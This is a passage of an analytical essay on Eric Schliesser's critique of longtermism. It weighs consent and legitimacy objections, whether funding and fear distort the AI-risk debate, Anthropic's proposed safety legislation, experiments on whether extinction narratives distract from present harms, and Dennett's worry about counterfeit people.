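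Schliesser offers no survey or interviews to support his diagnosis, but the comments under his posts provide a little evidence. Under the fourth post, on population, one reader wrote that others were "repulsed and frightened" by the ideology, and another saw a plan to push women back into breeding. Both comments fit Kukathas's account well. Under the sixth post, the hostile readers mostly said that value lock-in was implausible, which is a complaint about MacAskill's judgement and has little to do with conscience. So fear of becoming implicated probably explains the anger about babies better than the anger about the far future. Some longtermists see that they have trouble reaching people unlike themselves. *Longtermism*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, says that deeper argument motivates only a certain personality type, and reports a friend's remark that educated people who like graphs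 are good at convincing one another.

Even if the diagnosis is right, indignation alone can't be enough to block a policy. Pacifists pay taxes that fund armies, and many slaveholders were indignant about abolition. Schliesser's warning works better as a prediction. Citing Machiavelli and Spinoza, he says that this kind of indignation leads to political resistance, "and worse", and a movement that judges itself by its results has to include that backlash.

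### People who can't be asked

Few longtermists, if any, appear to have answered Schliesser directly. Nobody who commented under the sixth post identified as a longtermist, and one commenter, engels, admitted not having read MacAskill. But longtermists have written about consent and legitimacy in general, and some of what they say applies to his arguments.

One reply is that every lasting policy binds people who never agreed to it. The American constitution still constrains Americans more than two centuries later. Schmidt and Barrett note that between 20 and 35 percent of the carbon dioxide people emit today can stay in the atmosphere for thousands of years, so a government affects the far future even if it never considers it. Requiring the consent of the unborn would rule out all action, since nobody can obtain it.

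The political theorist Ludvig Beckman, whom Schmidt and Barrett discuss, goes further and argues that present governments don't rule future people at all, since future people can repeal the laws. This seems right for a pension scheme but fails for value lock-in, which later people can't repeal. The consent objection is therefore weak against ordinary long-term policy but strong against the lock-in MacAskill warns about, so longtermists can use it too. In *The Freedom of Future People*, Schmidt defends a "long-term liberalism" concerned with the freedom of people not yet born.

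Living people are a harder problem for longtermists because they can be asked whether they agree. Schmidt and Barrett say the tension between longtermism and political legitimacy "seems stark". On the common theories of legitimacy, a state may rule only by consent, through a fair democratic procedure, or under laws it can justify to all reasonable citizens, and citizens don't generally agree with longtermist priorities. Schmidt and Barrett suggest several ways to reduce the tension.

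The most promising argument is that extinction would also kill people alive today. According to Crary (2023), the existential risks that longtermists rank as most probable are misaligned AI and engineered pathogens, and a voter who cares nothing about the year 3000 has good reason to fear both. This argument helps many longtermists more than it helps MacAskill, whose priorities, as Piper notes, are unusual among them. Schmidt and Barrett also cite a survey in which most lawyers and laypeople said the law should protect future people much more than it does. That result is encouraging, but someone can want to protect future people and still reject MacAskill's plans for doing so.

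A more dangerous suggestion is that high enough stakes override the need for legitimacy. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill estimate that there could be 10^14 future people if humanity stays on Earth. A measure that cut the risk of extinction by one in a million would then be worth 100 million lives in expectation, and hardly any parliamentary vote could outweigh that. An exception for emergencies would therefore cover almost everything longtermists want to do. Schmidt and Barrett say that most theorists would reject this view of legitimacy, and that longtermists themselves should worry about a government in permanent emergency because it could lead to totalitarian lock-in. They are right, and any longtermist who accepted the argument would be the legislator Schliesser describes.

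If all future people had votes, which might seem more democratic, they would outvote the living by 10,000 to one, and somebody else would have to cast their votes for them. An official who could speak for future people but not overrule parliament would be much safer. Schmidt and Barrett add that if even experts are barely better than laypeople at steering the long run, this is a reason to rely on large and varied groups. Schliesser's doubts about forecasting support the same conclusion.

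### From the bookshop to the ministry

Suppose two movements want governments to license the training of powerful AI, because they fear that a company or a state will use it to entrench its values permanently. The first publishes books, which readers who disagree can put down, and if parliament passes a licensing law, it does so after hearing from opponents. The second pays for advisers inside the ministry, and one of them writes the first draft of the rules. Its arguments may be the same as the first movement's, and everyone may be acting legally, but companies that were never persuaded now have to obey, and citizens who find the purpose repugnant help to pay the inspectors. Kukathas is concerned with people who are forced in this way, so his concern doesn't extend to the first movement's books.

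Unions, churches and trade associations also lend staff and draft bills, but a minister can reject a draft. The decision is still the minister's if the minister knows who wrote the draft, has seen a rival version and employs people who can judge between them. Schliesser's account of central banking suggests how a minister could lose that control. A ministry that has relied on outside specialists for years may have nobody left who can tell whether a draft is any good. The advisers are then legislating, although nobody elected them or decided to give them the job.

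It also matters how hard the rules are to undo. Parliament can repeal a licensing law next year, but it could not repeal a treaty enforced by AGI, of the kind MacAskill described in 2025, if the enforcement worked as intended. People don't need a mandate to write a book in favour of such a treaty, but those who help to draft it need a much clearer mandate from living voters than people who draft a licensing law, even if they only want to keep the future open.

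## Whether money and fear distort the public debate about AI

In June 2023, Schliesser suggested that money had already distorted the public debate about AI. He was discussing an essay in *The Atlantic* by Daniel Dennett, who had warned that companies were making "counterfeit people". Dennett's reasoning starts from what he called the intentional stance, which means predicting and explaining what something does by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. People do this automatically with anything that seems to talk sensibly, and even experts can hardly help it, so companies can design software that nearly everybody will treat as a person. Dennett compared such software to forged money, which undermines the trust a society depends on, and he feared that the software would lead citizens to accept their own subjugation.

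Schliesser thought that Dennett's essay, and a similar one by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, had barely changed the public discussion. In his view, they had to compete with the idea that AGI will exterminate humanity, which he considered more far-fetched but scarier, and "much better funded and supported by powerful (rent-seeking) interests". He made the remark in one sentence of a paragraph he told hurried readers to skip, and gave no figures. The remark combines three claims that could be true or false separately: that the people who warn of extinction have more money, that their backers profit from the warning, and that the warning draws attention away from other concerns.

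The remark is about the AI debate in general, not about MacAskill. Schliesser had preferred to explain MacAskill's interest in AI by economic models rather than donors. Even in the Dennett post he gives two explanations at once. A story in which everyone dies might attract more attention than a story about fake people with no donors involved.

### Who pays for the warnings

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), who are critics of longtermism, report that Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in effective altruism, directed $336 million to AI safety research. The figure appears in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, their position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. The research they describe is on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, so the money didn't go to newspaper campaigns. It can still affect the debate, because journalists and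 officials later consult the researchers it supports.

Loi and colleagues also give the example of Max Katz, an outside adviser whom an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed with the American senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. Loi and colleagues call this a direct channel of influence. The placement gave Katz access to Heinrich, but they don't show that he changed Heinrich's mind about anything, or that the Senate neglected present harms as a result.

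Schliesser compares the money behind two groups, but neither he nor AlgorithmWatch gives a total for the people who work on bias, privacy or software that impersonates humans. FTX, one of the richest backers of longtermism, had also collapsed seven months before he wrote. The people who warn of extinction probably had more philanthropic money than Dennett's allies, but Schliesser doesn't establish this.

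There is far more company money, and it is harder to assign to a side. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites $25.2 billion of investment in generative AI in 2023, 75 times the Open Philanthropy figure. Investors spent that money on building the technology, not on warning people about it. We also can't simply count a company's lobbying budget as money behind the extinction story, because companies can lobby against safety rules as well as for them. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models partly because of the burden on the state's AI companies.

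### What the companies stand to gain

The claim about rent-seeking is easier to test now than it was in 2023, because the companies have made proposals. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, outlined possible legislation in late November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) bases it on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced systems. According to the summary in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases.

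David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called this "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. He argues that the fixed costs of complying with a rule can protect large companies from small competitors, even when the rule is the same for both. Suppose that auditing a model costs $10 million. A company with revenue of $50 billion would hardly notice, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend half of its revenue on the audit.

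Whether this applies to Amodei's plan depends on who has to comply. He proposes a law for frontier AI, the most advanced systems, and such a law could exempt the small custom models that Sacks says it would burden. An exemption would do less for a newcomer trying to reach the frontier, which would face the full burden just as it began to compete. It would also leave a gap, because safety advocates worry about smaller models that anyone can download and modify, as VandeHei and Allen note. Sacks has identified a real burden, but that doesn't show that Amodei wants the rules because of it. Venture capitalists such as Sacks also tend to gain when start-ups face few rules, so if interests are grounds for suspicion, his are too.

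Amodei's theory of how Anthropic does good makes it hard to separate his wish to help the company from his wish to help the world. He believes that a successful company with careful practices pushes its competitors to copy those practices, and he says this works better if the company is in the lead. Someone who believes this will often think that policies that help Anthropic also help the world. Amodei says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and it recently delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks.

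The political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere, but objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the proposals in Amodei's earlier essay, from September, all benefit Anthropic, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and an evaluator who earned a fifth of that for similar work at the next desk would eventually apply for a job there. Karpf also complains that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, but this objection is somewhat weaker now that Amodei is asking for a law. A law can require evaluators without making them independent, so the problem of pay remains.

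A bill that Anthropic circulated privately is better evidence of the company's interests than the essays are. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, and might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry"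 and that the company said it would revise the text.

Sacks accuses Anthropic of wanting rules that would overburden its rivals, while safety advocates say the rules it wants would constrain Anthropic too little. Both could be right, since costly paperwork and a high bar for government intervention would suit an established company. But Schliesser's phrase groups together people who want different things, since many of those who most fear extinction were fighting the company that is supposed to be their rent-seeking ally.

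The best reply to the claim about interests is that many people who warn of extinction have little to gain from doing so. Swoboda and colleagues point out that academics, politicians and civil society figures signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk alongside company executives. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said he left Google mainly so that he could criticise it freely. Executives in dangerous industries such as tobacco and energy have also usually played down the dangers. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and a researcher who lives on safety grants has some interest in keeping the subject prominent, though much less than someone with a stake in an AI company.

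Schliesser says Dennett deserves a hearing because he is an expert on how people come to treat things as persons and has little incentive to mislead anyone about it. This is a sensible test, and Hinton meets the part about incentives just as well. Hinton's expertise is in how AI systems work, not in forecasting catastrophes, so his warning doesn't settle the question, but it can't be attributed to rent-seeking.

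If the executives hoped that fear would win them favourable laws, they have had little success so far. VandeHei and Allen report that the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay brought no new laws and no real enforcement, only a voluntary accord signed at the White House. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, describes AI leaders as a growing political liability in Washington. This fits the view of Swoboda and colleagues that frightening the public is a risky strategy for a company that wants to avoid regulation. Still, a company that prefers a voluntary accord to a law might be fairly content with the result, whatever its chief executive intended.

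### Whether extinction crowds out other worries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about displacement directly. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 American and British participants. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

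The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the February experiment and 0.25 in June. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Participants considered these harms more likely than extinction throughout.

The one sign of distraction came in the May experiment, where people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so we would expect three or four to pass the usual 5 percent threshold by luck even if no effect were real. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the threshold. In June, with more participants, the rating went up by 0.11 points, which is indistinguishable from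 no change. The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or fraud, at least in the short run.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't show whether warnings about one danger distract a parliament from others. A participant can rate every danger nine out of ten, but a committee that spends a month on biological weapons has a month less for everything else, and a ministry can't spend the same money twice. Hoes and Gilardi also chose the headlines, so their experiments don't test Schliesser's complaint about which warnings become prominent. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human, similarly concludes that the experiments are evidence against a simple account of individual distraction but leave open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

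This limit matters more for Schliesser than for most critics, because he relies on institutions rather than voters' informed consent to keep democracy working. He thinks informed consent is probably impossible in a large society with specialised sciences, and he notes that people have abused this ideal to argue for taking the vote away from others. He also thinks powerful people have long controlled public attention, as the writers Walter Lippmann and Susan Stebbing saw about a century ago. So he does not share the deliberative democrats' view that laws get their authority from reasoned discussion among citizens.

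A commenter called Alex SL replied that even voters who aren't omniscient need some minimum of accurate information, which billionaires who own mass media can deny them. That seems right, and Schliesser's argument against the ideal of omniscient voters doesn't rule out a minimum. But if the rest of his argument is right, money does most of its harm by influencing the institutions that are supposed to correct voters' mistakes, and a survey of newspaper readers wouldn't detect that harm.

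Swoboda and colleagues look at institutions as well as readers. They reconstruct the distraction argument from several critics' writings as having two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases investment and hype, lets executives dominate policy discussions while advocating self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. The second is that if all this happens, the talk distracts from present harms.

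They argue convincingly that the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment in AI and the alarm about it. On politicians, they point out that Newsom signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing the one on catastrophic risk, and that President Biden's order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. They also question the second premise, because attention to one danger can increase attention to others. But they accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing bias from training data may do nothing to reduce the dangers that worry people who fear extinction.

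Their reply about the companies has held up less well. In 2025 they found limited evidence that companies consistently steer discussion towards future risks. But on a single day in November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both published essays about controlling superhuman AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call for a global pact to keep humans in control. Anthropic's draft bill would also let the government block a model only over catastrophic dangers. A legislature that spent its time on that bill could easily neglect fraud and discrimination. This is a reason to watch whether future risks displace present harms, but it doesn't show that they have, since Congress hasn't passed the bill and nobody knows what it would otherwise have done about fraud.

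Not all specialists have joined those who warn of extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk and chose the three that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 percent of them. Disinformation got 22.1 percent, while dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality, which is close to what Dennett feared, got 21.6 percent each. Random choices would have given every risk 12.5 percent, so no single worry dominates. The short period probably favoured present harms somewhat.

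AlgorithmWatch argues that concern about extinction displaces present harms, on grounds that don't depend on what readers or experts feel. Loi and colleagues argue that once people treat AGI as inevitable, the political question changes from which AI systems a society wants to how it can align the ones that are coming. They add that once longtermists count all future lives, preventing extinction always takes priority over present harms, so the two can't share an agenda. They also think this focus suits companies, because profits continue if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't.

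The argument about future lives is strong against a longtermist who would let such a calculation decide a budget. It doesn't apply to people who fear for those alive now, and that fear motivates much of the current debate. The point about profits was stronger in 2025 than it is now, because waiting up to 90 days between models would cost a leading company a lot. The remark about inevitability still holds. Amodei calls a pause infeasible as well as undesirable, and a public that accepts this has ruled out a pause before debating it.

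### From fake people to a surveillance society

Schliesser's other worry in the Dennett post is about fear. He calls Dennett's warning a partial "road to serfdom" thesis, after the economist Friedrich Hayek's book. In such a thesis, as he defines it, decision makers bring about an outcome they don't intend, the right kind of observer can foresee it, and it leads to a loss of political and economic freedom over the medium term, meaning more than a year or two but within an ordinary lifetime. Dennett's version is partial because it lacks a further step, in which people try to prevent the bad outcome and their precautions lock in something worse.

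Schliesser argues that fear of mistaking machines for people could lead the public to build a surveillance society. Companies want software that is pleasant to use, and they don't set out to damage democracy. But when people start to fear that the voices they meet online aren't human, governments and companies demand proof of identity, which means collecting information about real people in order to expose fake ones. Schliesser doesn't object to the checks that already do this, such as passwords, identity cards and passport controls, but he fears that a frightened public will accept much more. His argument is about counterfeit people, not extinction, though a government that monitored every large computer to prevent a catastrophe would raise a similar worry.

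Schliesser's argument is itself a forecast, and when he appeals to "the right kind of observer" he claims the sort of special knowledge that he criticises MacAskill for claiming. He can reply that his forecast covers decades, not millions of years, and concerns a mechanism people can watch as it develops. But he doesn't say how likely the outcome is or how much checking would be too much, so his thesis is more useful as a warning to people who draft laws than as a prediction.

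Schliesser gives lawmakers the moderate advice that their laws on expert advice should consider both the immediate danger from profit-hungry companies and the slower danger of surveillance. Dennett had recommended strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if nobody can prove negligence or bad intent. Schliesser notes that this is already common in product law, and it doesn't require the state to check every user in advance. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks also prefers liability to an approval regime. Liability suits counterfeit people quite well, because someone who has lost money to a fake person can sue, but it is a poor answer to extinction because no one would be alive to sue.

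Schliesser also uses Dennett's comparison with money to argue for calm. He suggests that kings made forgery a capital crime largely because it threatened their power. The death penalty for forgery disappeared when sovereignty passed to parliaments in the nineteenth century, partly, he suspects, because a pluralist society can survive some fake money. A commenter, Tim Worstall, pointed out that the law punished two offences. Some forgers made coins from cheap metal and cheated whoever accepted them. Others used the proper metal but bypassed the royal mint, and so cheated only the king, who took a cut of every coin. Worstall wondered whether AI might need the same distinction, between systems that fake being human and systems that merely come from people without the right to collect the profits. Schliesser agreed that this was fair. The distinction also suggests asking anyone who proposes licences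 for AI whether the law would still ban an equally safe model from a company that couldn't afford the licence.
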